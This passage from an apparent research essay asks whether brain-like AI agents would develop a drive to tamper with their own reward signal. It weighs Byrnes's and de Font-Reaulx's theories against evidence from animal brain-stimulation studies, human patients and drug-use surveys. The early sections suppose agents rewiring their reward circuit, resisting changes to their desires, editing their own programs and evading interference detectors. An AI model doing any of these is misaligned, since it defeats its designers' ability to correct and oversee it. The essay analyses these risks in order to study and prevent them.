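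But a person who cared only about reward might avoid cocaine too. If a high adds 100 units of reward and the resulting illness, debt and legal trouble subtract 300, a planner that predicts reward accurately will refuse the drug. Cleverer people would be better at foreseeing those harms, so Herd could also explain why they refuse. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a drug without those harms.

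Another commenter under the same essay found it plausible that people would choose wireheading after enough reflection, but didn't want it yet. Further thought might reveal a good reason to refuse, and waiting until people have more resources and security would allow longer and better wireheading. Both reasons for waiting could eventually disappear, so someone who thinks this way would turn down cocaine today but might accept a perfect substitute later. The fact that clever people avoid cocaine is therefore good evidence that understanding a drug doesn't create a craving for it, but weaker evidence about whether they would take a harmless one.

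### Values that match the reward function too closely

Byrnes's own account leads to what he calls a catch-22. The agent's values start out random, so reward has to change them before they are useful, and each change tends to make them better at predicting reward. If they predicted it perfectly, the agent would recognise that rewiring its reward circuit would bring an enormous reward, and would do it. But the agent won't want what its designers reward if its values predict reward badly.

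Past rewards can't determine which values the agent ends up with, because they are consistent with wanting either the signal or clean rooms. In a similar example from Byrnes, an agent that people punish whenever they catch it lying could learn either that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. These two lessons differ only in situations the agent hasn't yet experienced, and an intelligent agent constantly thinks of new situations.

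Suppose a robot's reward function gives 10 for a clean room and would give 1000 if the robot rewired its circuit. After cleaning many rooms, the robot values a clean room at 10, which matches the reward. It has never rewired itself and values rewiring at 0, which is too low by 1000. Its designers want it to keep this error, but the learning rule would correct the error as soon as the robot tried rewiring. A more intelligent robot might correct it without ever rewiring itself, if it could generalise well enough from what it knew about the circuit. Byrnes answers that designers should judge an update by whether it brings the agent's values closer to what they intended, and so should block one that makes rewiring more attractive, even though it would improve the agent's predictions.

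One way to do this would be to stop the agent's desires from changing at some point while it goes on learning facts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that this is too crude, because the agent may learn the wrong desire first. For example, if its designers want it not to mislead people, it will probably learn to want not to get caught first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch it. Stopping its desires from changing at that point would preserve the desire not to get caught.

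Byrnes thinks that blocking only some updates is more promising, and he suspects that the human brain does this with compassion. He hypothesises that part of the brain learns to recognise thoughts about other people only while someone is physically present, but can still respond to thoughts of someone far away. This would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends when they could get away with it. Similarly, a designer might make an agent's desires stop updating whenever something interferes with its reward circuit, provided the agent couldn't fool or disable whatever detected the interference.

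An agent that wanted to protect its desires could do so more easily as it became more intelligent and understood itself better. For example, it might edit its program so that its desires change more slowly. Byrnes expects most agents to resist changes to their desires, but he doesn't consider this inevitable, since people often think their own desires have changed for the better over the years.

Desires that no longer change may also work badly in new situations. Suppose designers give an agent a fixed desire for human flourishing, and it then encounters a technology that fits some parts of that concept and not others. A person could keep thinking about the technology and notice their innate social reactions to it. An agent without such reactions might form an almost arbitrary preference. If the agent's values instead closely match its reward function, designers can at least read the function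 and anticipate some of what the agent will do. Byrnes describes the choice between the two dangers as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

### Reward as evidence

The difficulty would be smaller if an agent could learn from reward and also recognise when a reward was misleading. De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed in a May talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, that human minds already do this. The theory starts from a puzzle about what plays the part of reward in people. It should be simple enough to be an innate teaching signal, but it should also be what people are ultimately trying to achieve, and it is hard to find one thing that meets both requirements.

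De Font-Reaulx considers two rival views of reward. Nativism identifies reward with the innate signals that things like food, sex and injury produce. These signals are simple enough to learn from, but nativism implies that love and science are only ways to get more of them, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. The goal-based view identifies reward with achieving things that people want for their own sake, such as their children's flourishing. People presumably learn to want such things, but on this view learning already requires a goal, so the view can't explain where the goals came from. It also treats an abstract goal and the taste of sugar as the same kind of thing, although they work very differently in the mind.

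Evidentialism holds that the mind tries to estimate and increase a hidden quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about this quantity rather than the aim itself. Similarly, signals from the retina help a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. A manufactured reward signal is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know the cause. Reasoning can also change values directly, as when a person wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

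In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u of each step, and the agent never observes θ directly. After each step it receives an observation, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on θ and on what happened. It keeps a probability b for each possible θ, given its history h, and averages over them to estimate the value of a situation s:

b(θ) = P(θ | h)

V(s) = Σ b(θ) V(s; θ)

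V(s; θ) is the value s would have if θ were the true parameter. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case where the reward signal is always accurate, so the signal and the aim are the same number.

An invented example shows how such an agent could discount a reward signal it triggered itself. The agent is 60% sure that clean rooms have basic value. If they do, a reward follows cleaning 90% of the time, and if they don't, 30% of the time. After one reward, the agent is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%, sure that clean rooms have basic value. If the agent instead shorts its own reward wire, the signal is certain to arrive either way, so the agent learns nothing from it and stays 60% sure.

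The estimate approaches the true value only if the agent's model of how the signals arise is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx adds that an agent can do without these probabilities and use the ordinary error-driven update, as long as the signal is right on average for each kind of step. If basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the agent would keep overvaluing cake no matter how much cake it ate.

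The ordinary update raises the value of whatever came before the reward, regardless of what caused the signal, so it doesn't protect an agent that shorts its reward wire. A brain-like agent that learned this way might know that it had faked the signal and still want to do it again. To discount the signal as evidentialism describes, it would need an update that depended on the signal's cause. People can discount some illusions, but knowing that a drug caused a feeling doesn't always stop them from wanting the drug again.

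The agent must also be nearly certain that the signal itself has no basic value. Suppose it assigns a 95% chance to clean rooms being what matters and a 5% chance to the signal. If honest work is worth 10 on either hypothesis and shorting the wire would produce 1000 units of signal, shorting has an expected value of 50, compared with 10 for honest work, so the agent will do it. Cohen and his co-authors raised this problem for agents that learn their goal from reward. Designers could rule out the signal hypothesis from the start, but then the protection would come from their choice and not from treating reward as evidence.

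De Font-Reaulx's account may not explain what makes a manufactured signal misleading. It defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that governs how motivated an agent is, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. This lets us describe a person as aiming at holiness even if nothing is holy. But if there is no fact about what has basic value, it is unclear why an addict's estimate should count as wrong. This is less of a problem for a machine, because its designers can specify the hidden quantity, such as what a particular person wants.

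De Font-Reaulx could not name a well-known learning algorithm that works this way, but thought some Bayesian ones could be adapted. Designers would therefore have to build this kind of learning into the agent, or training would have to produce it. Gwern's planner shows that training can produce part of it, since the frozen network uses each payout as evidence about which arm is good. But its training never settled whether the network values being on the good arm apart from the payouts.

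An agent that treated reward as uncertain evidence might also be more cautious. In a forum comment under the name paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx argues that such an agent would hesitate to do anything irreversible, because later evidence might show that it had been wrong about what was valuable. Rewiring its own reward circuit would be a clear case, since that would destroy the source of that evidence. The agent would become less cautious as it grew more certain, so it would have little reason to hesitate if it became very confident in a mistaken estimate of what was valuable.

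## Evidence from rats and people whose reward circuits were stimulated

No one can run the four checks on a brain-like agent yet, but experimenters have given animals and a few people a way to switch on parts of their own reward circuits. These cases are relevant mostly to the third check. Nearly every subject felt the stimulation before they could seek it, so the results are better evidence about what an agent wants after trying its reward signal than about what it wants beforehand.

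### The first self-stimulating rats

James Olds discovered the effect by chance. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. He and Peter Milner then let rats trigger the current themselves, and reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) that the animals worked for it energetically. But in one early survey of 76 points in rats' brains, the animals stimulated themselves repeatedly at only 36 and avoided stimulation at 11.

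Rats will even pursue the current over food and water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), and they pursue it most eagerly just after receiving some. An early explanation was that the current felt good. Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain".

The rats' behaviour alone does not show what they wanted. Credit assignment could explain why the first rat went back, since the current would have raised the value the rat placed on that part of the field. This would not require the rat to have any concept of the current. A rat at a lever might similarly want the lever pressed, like the robot that wants its button pressed.

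It is also unclear what the current does. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues point out in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020) that rats work for currents too weak to activate many dopamine fibres directly. For decades, the leading explanation was that the current excites other cells, which then excite the dopamine neurons. Their results fit better with two parallel routes that meet further on, only one of which runs through dopamine. A rat that works for current may therefore not be working for a burst of dopamine. Later experimenters avoided this problem with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a laser can switch on only those cells.

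### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan distinguishes two things that the word "pleasure" can mean: liking, which is the enjoyment of something, and wanting, which is the pull towards it. Animals can't describe either, so researchers infer wanting from how hard an animal works and liking from signs such as its facial reactions to a taste. One can increase without the other. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which stimulating the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, made rats pursue sugar harder but didn't increase their facial signs of enjoying it.

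Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, tested whether stimulating dopamine neurons is pleasant. Their mice pressed a lever for five seconds of laser stimulation and did not slow down over two consecutive one-hour sessions. For four mice, the experimenters then kept the laser on for as long as the mouse held the lever down. As training went on, these mice pressed just as often but let go sooner, whereas a mouse that enjoyed the stimulation should have learned to hold on.

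Four mice are too few to settle the matter, and they may not have discovered that holding the lever down worked. Rossi and colleagues also acknowledge that the pleasure might come later, or from the change when the stimulation stops. But if wanting can occur without enjoyment, a machine would not need feelings to develop a drive to wirehead.

### A signal that teaches and a signal that rats want

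If animals want the dopamine burst of an ordinary prediction error for its own sake, then ordinary learning already involves a mild form of wireheading. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* by comparing two strengths of stimulation. Six rats received 20 light pulses over one second, which is close to the rate of a natural burst but lasts longer. Five rats received 50 pulses per second, which is faster than these neurons normally fire and typical of self-stimulation experiments.

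The rats first heard two sounds, one followed by sugar pellets and the other by stimulation of their dopamine neurons. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation, and the experimenters raised the number of presses required from one to an average of five and then ten. In the final test, the rats could press either lever while the sounds played, but received neither pellets nor stimulation.

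The final test, Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, can show whether a sound brings a particular outcome to mind. If the sound paired with stimulation makes a rat press the stimulation lever specifically, the rat must have some representation of stimulation and be motivated to get it. A sound that had acquired only a general value would make the rat press both levers more.

| | 20 pulses per second (6 rats) | 50 pulses per second (5 rats) |
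|---|---|---|
| One press for each stimulation | Pressed reliably | Pressed reliably |
| Five or ten presses on average | Pressing fell off, though the rats still worked for pellets | Worked about as hard as for pellets |
| Sound paired with stimulation | No clear increase on either lever | More presses on the stimulation lever |
| Sound paired with pellets | More presses on the pellet lever | More presses on the pellet lever |

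Rats still learned when the stimulation was weaker. Millard and colleagues ran a blocking experiment on nine other rats, adding a sound to a light that already predicted food. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons at 20 pulses per second as the food arrived, the rats learned about the sound, as Steinberg's rats had. After the experimenters made them ill following a meal of that food, the rats responded less to the sound, which showed that they had connected it with that particular food. The same nine rats readily pressed a lever for stimulation at 50 pulses per second.

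The difference seems to lie in how fast the neurons fire. In recordings from seven neurons, the two kinds of train produced similar numbers of impulses, but the faster train produced them in less time. In three rats, the faster train also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from these neurons. Millard and colleagues conclude that a natural prediction error can drive learning without being a reward, while an abnormally strong burst becomes a sensory event that rats seek for its own sake.

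This fits Byrnes's view that an agent can learn from a signal without wanting it, but the support is limited. With six rats, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the weaker stimulation, and the sound paired with that stimulation did produce a small difference between the levers, though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The finding is more secure than the group size suggests, because a second set of rats gave the same result and the two groups differed greatly in how hard they worked. The comparison with food is more awkward, because a real pellet caused about the same peak dopamine release as the 50-pulse train, and the release lasted longer. The stronger train therefore makes the neurons fire abnormally fast, but it does not clearly release an abnormal amount of dopamine.

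Another laboratory found that rats do seek the weaker signal when getting it takes little effort. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, let rats poke their noses into a hole for one second of laser stimulation at 20 pulses per second. The rats poked more than control animals even when the stimulation came alone. When a light and a tone accompanied it, they poked far more, and the difference appeared within the first ten minutes. Millard's 20-pulse rats also poked a great deal when one poke was enough, but they gave up when the signal required more effort. Their behavior resembles a weak wireheading drive. The effect of the light and tone suggests that the animals may be partly seeking the events that accompany the signal.

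Applying these results to a machine requires the further assumption that it resembles these rats. A brain-like agent with write access to its reward signal could set it far above any level it had experienced in training. Under that assumption, years of learning from an ordinary signal without craving it would be little reassurance that the agent would not crave an enormous one.

### What animals will give up for stimulation

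Most animals in these experiments stop working for the signal at some point, whereas an animal with a strong wireheading drive would keep going whatever it had to do or give up. The rats studied by Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues had to hold down a lever to earn stimulation of their dopamine neurons. They spent almost all their time working when the stimulation was strong and required little time on the lever, but spent more time grooming, exploring and resting when the experimenters weakened the stimulation or made them hold the lever longer.

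In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) let mice choose between a drop of tasty fat solution and an artificial reward, which was either cocaine or laser stimulation of dopamine neurons. The stimulation was either short (two bursts) or long (30 bursts). The mice were not short of food. The table gives the number of mice with each preference.

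| Alternative to the fat | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation (68 mice) | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Long stimulation (27 mice) | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Long stimulation with a risk of shock (27 mice) | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Cocaine (49 mice) | 22 | 0 | 27 |

The mice in the third row all preferred the long stimulation at first, but two-thirds changed their preference when the experimenters added the risk of a mild foot shock. Experience with an artificial reward therefore didn't alone determine what a mouse would choose. The choice also depended on the strength of the signal, the risk of a shock, and differences between individuals.

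A mouse's choices followed the dopamine response to the cue that announced each reward, not the response to the reward itself. Mice that preferred fat and mice that preferred short stimulation had similar dopamine responses to the laser. These results fit the distinction between a reward signal and the learned value that guides a choice, but they don't show which kind of planner a mouse has, because a cue could bring to mind either a predicted reward or an outcome the mouse already values.

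The same experiments tested a worrying consequence of the standard learning formula. If a laser held the prediction error at 1 whatever the animal expected, the value of its cue would keep rising instead of levelling off. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would rise by 0.1 on every trial and reach 50 after 500 trials. The mice's dopamine response to the laser did persist after they had learned to expect it, while their response to the fat disappeared. But when 29 mice had more than 500 further trials over four weeks, the response to the laser's cue did not grow. Mice that had shown no preference shifted slightly towards the fat.

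Something in the brain apparently limits the growth that the formula predicts. A machine whose programmers used the formula unchanged might lack this limit. If an agent raised its reward signal to a fixed level, it would eventually expect that level, and the prediction error would vanish. But if it overwrote the prediction error itself, the value it placed on doing so would grow without end.

Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, found that only a fraction of mice kept stimulating their dopamine neurons when this could bring an electric shock. In the 2026 study, 52 of 124 mice (42%) persisted when every third stimulation carried a risk of shock. In a similar experiment with cocaine, reported in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, only 8 of 35 mice (23%) persisted. The shocks were mild and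 brief, so even the mice that persisted may not have had a strong drive to wirehead.

The mice in the 2018 study were genetically identical, according to NCCR Synapsy, the Swiss research centre behind the work. The persistent ones had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which takes part in decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. When the experimenters strengthened this connection in mice that had given up, the mice became compulsive, and weakening it in compulsive mice had the opposite effect. Whether the reward signal comes to dominate an animal's behaviour can therefore depend on how its brain makes decisions, as well as on the signal. Designers of a brain-like agent might be able to intervene at a similar point, though no one has shown this.

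### Rats that want the object instead

Stimulation can also make an animal want whatever is in front of it. Warlow and colleagues put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked them when touched, and a laser stimulated the central amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched it once or twice, kept away, and often tried to bury it. Stimulated rats touched it about five times on the first day and eight times on the third. They flinched at each shock and came back, sometimes chewing the rod, and all five that faced a barrier climbed over it to reach the rod.

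Most of the rats did not seem to want the stimulation itself. Only 7 of 29 worked much for it when it came without a shock, and those 7 were no more attracted to the rod than the others. An identical rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock did not especially attract the rats. In another test, rats chose between sugar and cocaine, one of which was paired with the laser. They chose the paired reward 87% of the time, whichever it was, while control rats chose it about half the time.

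Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats and recorded more shocks, about 14 per session compared with fewer than 2 for the controls. This time more than half the rats worked for the laser by itself. But the 11 that never did were still drawn to the rod and took nearly as many shocks as the others. Every rat could have gotten the laser painlessly by staying close to the rod without touching it, but they all touched it.

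This is a version of Turner's test, in which an agent can get the reward without doing the task. A rat that wanted only the stimulation should have taken the painless option, provided it could tell what switched on the laser. The rats' behaviour is strong evidence that stimulating a motivational circuit does not necessarily make the stimulation itself the goal.

The parallel with credit assignment is less close. When the experimenters switched the laser off, the rats' contact with the rod fell to about a fifth of its earlier level or less, and it returned when they switched the laser back on. A learned value should have faded more gradually. While it was on, the laser seems mainly to have made the rod more attractive, rather than giving the rats a lasting desire for it.

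Laboratories disagree about how much stimulation of the central amygdala appeals to rats by itself. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024), rats licked an empty bottle to earn it. *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* (2022) describes rats that preferred cocaine with stimulation to the same cocaine without it by four to one. Most of them also worked for the stimulation alone, but only at low to moderate rates.

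### Heath's patients

In 1950, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of people with severe psychiatric or neurological illness, many of them hospital patients diagnosed with schizophrenia. His 1963 paper *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* describes two patients, one with narcolepsy and one with epilepsy, who could stimulate several parts of their own brains.

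Heath concluded that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The man with epilepsy most often pressed a button that irritated him, because he wanted to recover a memory and the current seemed to bring him close to it. An observer who only counted his presses would have thought he craved the current, and an observer could make the same mistake with a rat.

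A later patient, whom Heath called B-19, behaved more like the rats in the popular story. In 1972 Heath and Charles Moan reported that this 24-year-old gay man pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. They were using the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute in the laboratory.

The experiment treated the man's sexuality as a disease and exposed him to the risks of brain surgery for no legitimate medical purpose. People so ill, and so dependent on the doctors running the experiments, probably could not freely refuse. These failings also weaken the evidence, because a patient in that position may do and say what the doctor hopes for. Heath also reported on a few unusual patients without adequate controls. B-19's case shows at most that one person strongly wanted stimulation after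 trying it.

### A patient who tampered with her stimulator

The clearest human case comes from treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus and a dial to adjust the current. The stimulation also caused erotic sensations. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she used the device all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

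Her case is the closest of these to reward tampering by someone who understood the machinery. Knowing that the device produced the feeling helped her look for more of it. This knowledge didn't make her discount the feeling, which evidentialism suggests a person could do. But she still had other desires, and she sometimes begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back.

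Her requests resemble those of an agent that foresees a lapse and tries to put the signal out of its reach. They failed because someone could always give the stimulator back. A brain-like agent that wanted to protect its values this way would need a barrier it could not remove after its desires changed.

One case shows that this outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Doctors publish such cases because they are unusual, and rarely write about patients who use the same dial sensibly. Mind Hacks mentions a similar case from 2005, in a man receiving deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which an implant sends regular pulses of current into the brain.

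Results from larger groups of patients are less alarming. Surgeons often treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps control movement. In most studies, compulsive gambling, shopping and overuse of medication became less common after the operation, according to the 2018 review *Efficacy of Invasive and Non-Invasive Brain Modulation Interventions for Addiction*. This may be partly because patients then need less dopamine medication. Some patients develop new addictive behaviour, which *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (2026) attributes to misplaced electrodes or medication doses that remained too high. But surgeons choose this target to improve movement rather than produce reward, so these patients are weak evidence about what people would do with a stronger reward signal.

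### Dopamine medication in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Addictive Disorders* (2022) reports that some patients come to feel compelled to take more of their medication than they need, even when it causes involuntary movements and other side effects. These patients want a drug that acts on their reward circuits, though they might want it partly because it relieves stiffness and low mood.

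Other patients develop compulsions unrelated to getting the drug, most often gambling and sex. These occur mainly with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. *True vignettes*, a 2026 collection of cases, includes a woman who went to buy a vacuum cleaner and found the machines fascinating. She bought a second for upstairs, one for her son and a small handheld one, and still looked at them whenever she visited the department store. Another patient began hiring professional cuddlers by the hour. The collection presents these cases as striking rather than typical.

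The woman wanted vacuum cleaners, though a drug acting on her dopamine system had caused the desire. One possible explanation is credit assignment. When a drug acts for hours, the brain has no single moment of reward to connect with swallowing the tablet, so it may assign the extra value to whatever the patient is doing or thinking about. A quick, noticeable effect would be easier to connect with the dose. This explanation is an extrapolation from the learning rule, and neither group of patients was in an experiment that could confirm it.

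Too much dopamine activity may also make people and animals less responsive to bad outcomes. In *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* (2018), experimenters activated a dopamine pathway in animals working for sugar. The animals normally took less sugar when it might bring a shock, but with the pathway active they took as much as if there were no shocks. A fault in a brain-like agent's reward machinery could likewise make it pursue an ordinary goal recklessly without making it want the reward signal.

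### Before and after the first try

Experiments on stimulated animals can't show whether an agent would want the reward signal before experiencing it, because a rat can only learn what an electrode will do by feeling it. Olds gave his rat its first bursts of stimulation, and Millard's rats received stimulation after a sound for ten days before they had a lever. By the time they pressed for it, their values had had many chances to change.

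The patients knew in advance that they would receive an electrode or a drug, but they accepted it to treat pain or another illness. The woman with the thalamic electrode discovered its erotic effect afterwards, and the woman whose medication made her interested in vacuum cleaners presumably didn't take it for that effect. Their compulsions are therefore weak evidence about whether understanding the reward system creates a desire to stimulate it.

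A closer test would involve people who know that stimulation can be intensely rewarding but have never felt it. Few healthy people ask a surgeon for an electrode, as Byrnes's account predicts. But the danger of surgery could also explain their reluctance, just as the harms of cocaine could explain why clever people avoid the drug.

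## Evidence from people who can take drugs or choose simulated happiness

Far more people have had to decide whether to take drugs than whether to use brain electrodes, and most first make that decision before they have felt any effect. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what an agent wants before its first try than the stimulation experiments are.

### The argument from abstention

The argument starts from the premise that people learn what to want from an internal reward signal. Many people know that certain drugs act on the brain's reward circuits, yet most do not seek those drugs. Knowing about these circuits therefore does not by itself create a desire to trigger them.

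A few well-informed people would refute the claim that understanding one's reward circuitry always produces a strong wireheading drive, if they could easily take a rewarding drug, had no other reason to refuse it and still didn't want it. But no number of abstainers can rule out a weak drive that other desires usually outweigh. Turner thinks reward will rarely be an agent's main goal, but he concedes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people are the strongest remaining evidence against this view, since some value reward strongly and many seem to value it weakly.

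The argument assumes that abstainers could get the drug, since someone who has never had the chance to take heroin hasn't refused it. It also assumes that taking the drug wouldn't make them lose something they want more. A third assumption is that the drug produces the reward signal, but people usually seek drugs for pleasure or relief, which may depend on other brain signals. Finally, the argument assumes that people are similar enough to a brain-like agent for the result to apply to it.

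People who have never tried a drug provide evidence about how knowledge alone affects desire. Those who tried it and stopped provide evidence about whether a few experiences are enough to take over a person's values. Dependence shows how strong the desire can become after repeated use.

### People who have never tried the drug

About 331 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2024, or 6.2% of the world's population aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Most of them used cannabis, and only 25 million used cocaine, or about 1 in 200 people that age. In the United States, where cocaine is easier to find than in most countries, 15.4% of adults had tried it by 2025 and 2.4% had tried heroin, according to survey tables from SAMHSA, the government agency for substance use and mental health.

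We can infer little about desire from these figures without knowing who had the chance to try the drugs. *Comparative epidemiology of initial drug opportunities and transitions to first use* (Van Etten and Anthony, 1999) used American surveys from 1979 to 1994 to estimate that 51% of residents had ever had an opportunity to try marijuana, 23% cocaine and 5% heroin.

*Male-Female Differences in Transitions from First Drug Opportunity to First Use* (Van Etten and Anthony, 2001) looked at different age groups among 87,915 people surveyed between 1991 and 1993. Interviewers asked each person how old they were when they first had a chance to try a drug "if you had wanted to", and how old they were when they first used it. The table gives the results for people aged 30 to 44.

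| Drug | Men who had a chance | Of those, tried it | Women who had a chance | Of those, tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 80% | 75% | 66% | 71% |
| Hallucinogens | 30% | 69% | 17% | 65% |
| Cocaine | 46% | 57% | 29% | 55% |
| Heroin | 13% | 24% | 5% | 30% |

More than half of the people who had a chance to try cocaine tried it. Of every 100 men in this age group, about 26 had used cocaine, 20 had turned down every chance and 54 had never had a chance. So nearly three-quarters of the men who had never used cocaine had never had the opportunity, and the same was true of about 84% of the women who had never used it. About 90% of the men who had never used heroin had never had a chance to try it.

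This considerably weakens the argument from abstention, though less than one might conclude from the percentages. People who want a drug look for it, so some people may never have had a chance to take it because they didn't want it. People who get a chance are also more likely to have friends who use drugs, and a randomly chosen person would probably accept less often than they did. Among people aged 45 and over, who grew up when cocaine was less common, only 33% of the men and 26% of the women who had a chance to use it did so.

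In the 1999 results, the vast majority of people who ever used a drug did so within a year of their first opportunity. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that hearing about a drug doesn't make people want to try it. These users had not felt the drug's effects before then, so something else made them willing. It could have been curiosity, a wish to join in with friends, or a liking for alcohol that made other drugs seem promising. An agent with its reward circuit within reach is more like someone offered a drug at a party than someone who has to seek one out, so it may not need a strong desire to use the circuit.

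### People who try it and stop

A few presses of the reward button changed what the cleaning robot wanted, but cocaine does not usually change what people want so quickly. According to SAMHSA's tables, about 40.7 million American adults in 2025 had ever used cocaine, while only 4.9 million people aged 12 or over had used it in the past year. So at least 88% of the adults who had tried it had not used it in the past year. The same calculation for heroin gives at least 90%. Some of these people had been dependent and had struggled to stop, and a household survey misses people who are in prison or have died.

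*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a large survey of American adults to estimate how many users become dependent. Dependence is a clinical diagnosis based on signs such as withdrawal symptoms and failed attempts to cut down. The percentages in the table come from a passage that Drug Policy Facts quotes.

| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in their lives |
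|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

About four in five cocaine users never become dependent, so an intense artificial reward does not necessarily take over a person's values. Nicotine has by far the highest lifetime rate of dependence among users, although few people would call a cigarette more intense than cocaine. One possible explanation is that smoking gives the brain more chances to learn. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs of each gets 200 small doses, and each can slightly raise the learned value of smoking. Cocaine dependence tends to develop sooner, with about 70% of the people who ever become dependent doing so within ten years, compared with about 23% for nicotine.

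Dependence does not prove a strong wireheading drive. Many dependent people keep their jobs and look after their children, and some take the drug mainly to avoid withdrawal. The rate of dependence also varies with circumstances. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who returned from Vietnam in 1971. She found that nearly half had tried heroin or opium there, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to get, and that about a fifth had become addicted. Only about one in eight of the addicted men relapsed within three years of coming home.

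The soldiers are evidence for both sides. More than half never tried a narcotic, even though narcotics were cheap and easy to get. But the share who did was many times higher than among Americans at home, so much of the abstention at home must have depended on circumstances. Availability alone can't explain the difference, because the war also gave soldiers boredom and fear to escape from.

### Other reasons to refuse

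A person may want a drug's effect and still refuse it because of the danger. Illegal drugs also vary in content and strength, so a buyer may doubt that one will feel good. Governments identified 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, and Chloé Carpentier, who led the research for the UN report, told UN News, "We don't always know what we are taking".

The law may affect drug use less through punishment than people assume. The *World Drug Report 2026*, from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), estimates that police and courts dealt with 5.9 million people for drug offences in 2024, about two-thirds of them for use or possession. Those roughly 3.9 million people equal a little over 1% of the number who used drugs that year, though the risk is much higher in some countries and for some groups. Prohibition also raises prices and makes sellers harder to find, so many people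 never have the chance to refuse drugs.

Alcohol gives some idea of what happens when these obstacles are smaller. It also acts on reward circuits, and it is legal for adults in most countries, fairly cheap and socially accepted. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* reports that 24.0% of Americans aged 12 or over used an illicit drug in the past year. In the agency's tables, the share is 68.5% when alcohol and nicotine are included. So most people do use drugs that act on reward, although many of them drink for the taste or the company and most drink moderately.

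Stigma and concern for one's family are harder to classify. They are confounds in a test of whether a person feels any pull toward the drug, but on the current-value account they are also examples of what protects people. As with the other harms of cocaine, either kind of planner could refuse a drug for these reasons.

### Choosing between a drug and something else

Drug-choice experiments remove some of these obstacles, since the experimenter supplies a pure drug for free. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between an injection of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. They found that 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine didn't reverse the preference, and rats that had escalated their cocaine use also chose the sweet water.

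Social contact can also draw animals away from a drug. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, trained rats to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. Even rats that had taken a great deal of the drug nearly always chose the other rat. They returned to the drug when the experimenters made them wait for the other rat or punished them for choosing it.

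Delay may also explain part of the saccharin result, because a taste registers at once while injected cocaine takes several seconds to act. The mice in the previous section split almost evenly between cocaine and fat, so the outcome depends on the details of the experiment. All these animals had already experienced the drug, so their choices, like those of the stimulated rats, are no evidence of whether they would have wanted it beforehand.

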